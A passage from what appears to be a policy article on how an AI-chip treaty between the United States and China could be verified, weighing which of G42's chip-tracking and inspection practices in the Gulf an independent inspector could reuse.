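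China's known factories are a bigger problem than secret ones. The paper's plan would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, so China would have to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips. The paper considers only whether this is technically possible, not how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. Tracking new chips would also not cover the millions that already exist.

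### What a treaty inspector could reuse

Several Gulf practices would be useful under a treaty, if someone other than the operator and its government ran the checks.

| Gulf practice | Use under a treaty | What an independent inspector would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by signal delay | Show that declared chips are still in the country | Reference servers under neutral control, and a version for Chinese chips |
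| G42's planned view of its chips | A model for declaring chips to inspectors | Production records from every chipmaker, including China's |
| G42's planned cryptographic tracking | Evidence of how much work the chips did | Meters and network taps that both sides have examined |
| The Regulated Technology Environment | Keeps chips in a few guarded places | Regular access for inspectors whom the host did not choose |
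| Customer checks | Help to identify foreign users | Ownership records from outside the host country |
| No equivalent | | A right to visit undeclared sites, and protection for whistleblowers |

Checks built into American chips would be the hardest to extend to China. Chinese officials would have good reason to fear that an Nvidia security feature could be used to spy on them, and American officials would have the same fear about Huawei's. Equipment outside the chip is easier for both sides to examine, and engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use.

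Secrecy is another obstacle, because neither country would let a rival's inspector copy its best models. Confidential computing might help. It runs an agreed test on encrypted data inside protected hardware and reveals only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. In Abu Dhabi, it could let an inspector check whether a job broke the rules without reading Emirati medical records. But Baker and colleagues expect hackers to be able to defeat existing versions.

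G42 has offered its framework as a "replicable blueprint" for the countries in Pax Silica. Those countries might well find it useful, since they also buy American chips. But China is not a member, and the framework covers only American chips inside G42's infrastructure.

A treaty between the United States and China would still have to include the Gulf. Otherwise, either country could rent chips there for work that the treaty prohibited at home. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot projects and for experts to try to defeat the proposed devices. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would be a good place for both, because G42 wants to keep its access to chips and already accepts more scrutiny than most cloud companies. A trial there could measure how often a power meter or network tap missed a violation or raised a false alarm. China would have little reason to trust the results unless its own experts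 could repeat the tests.
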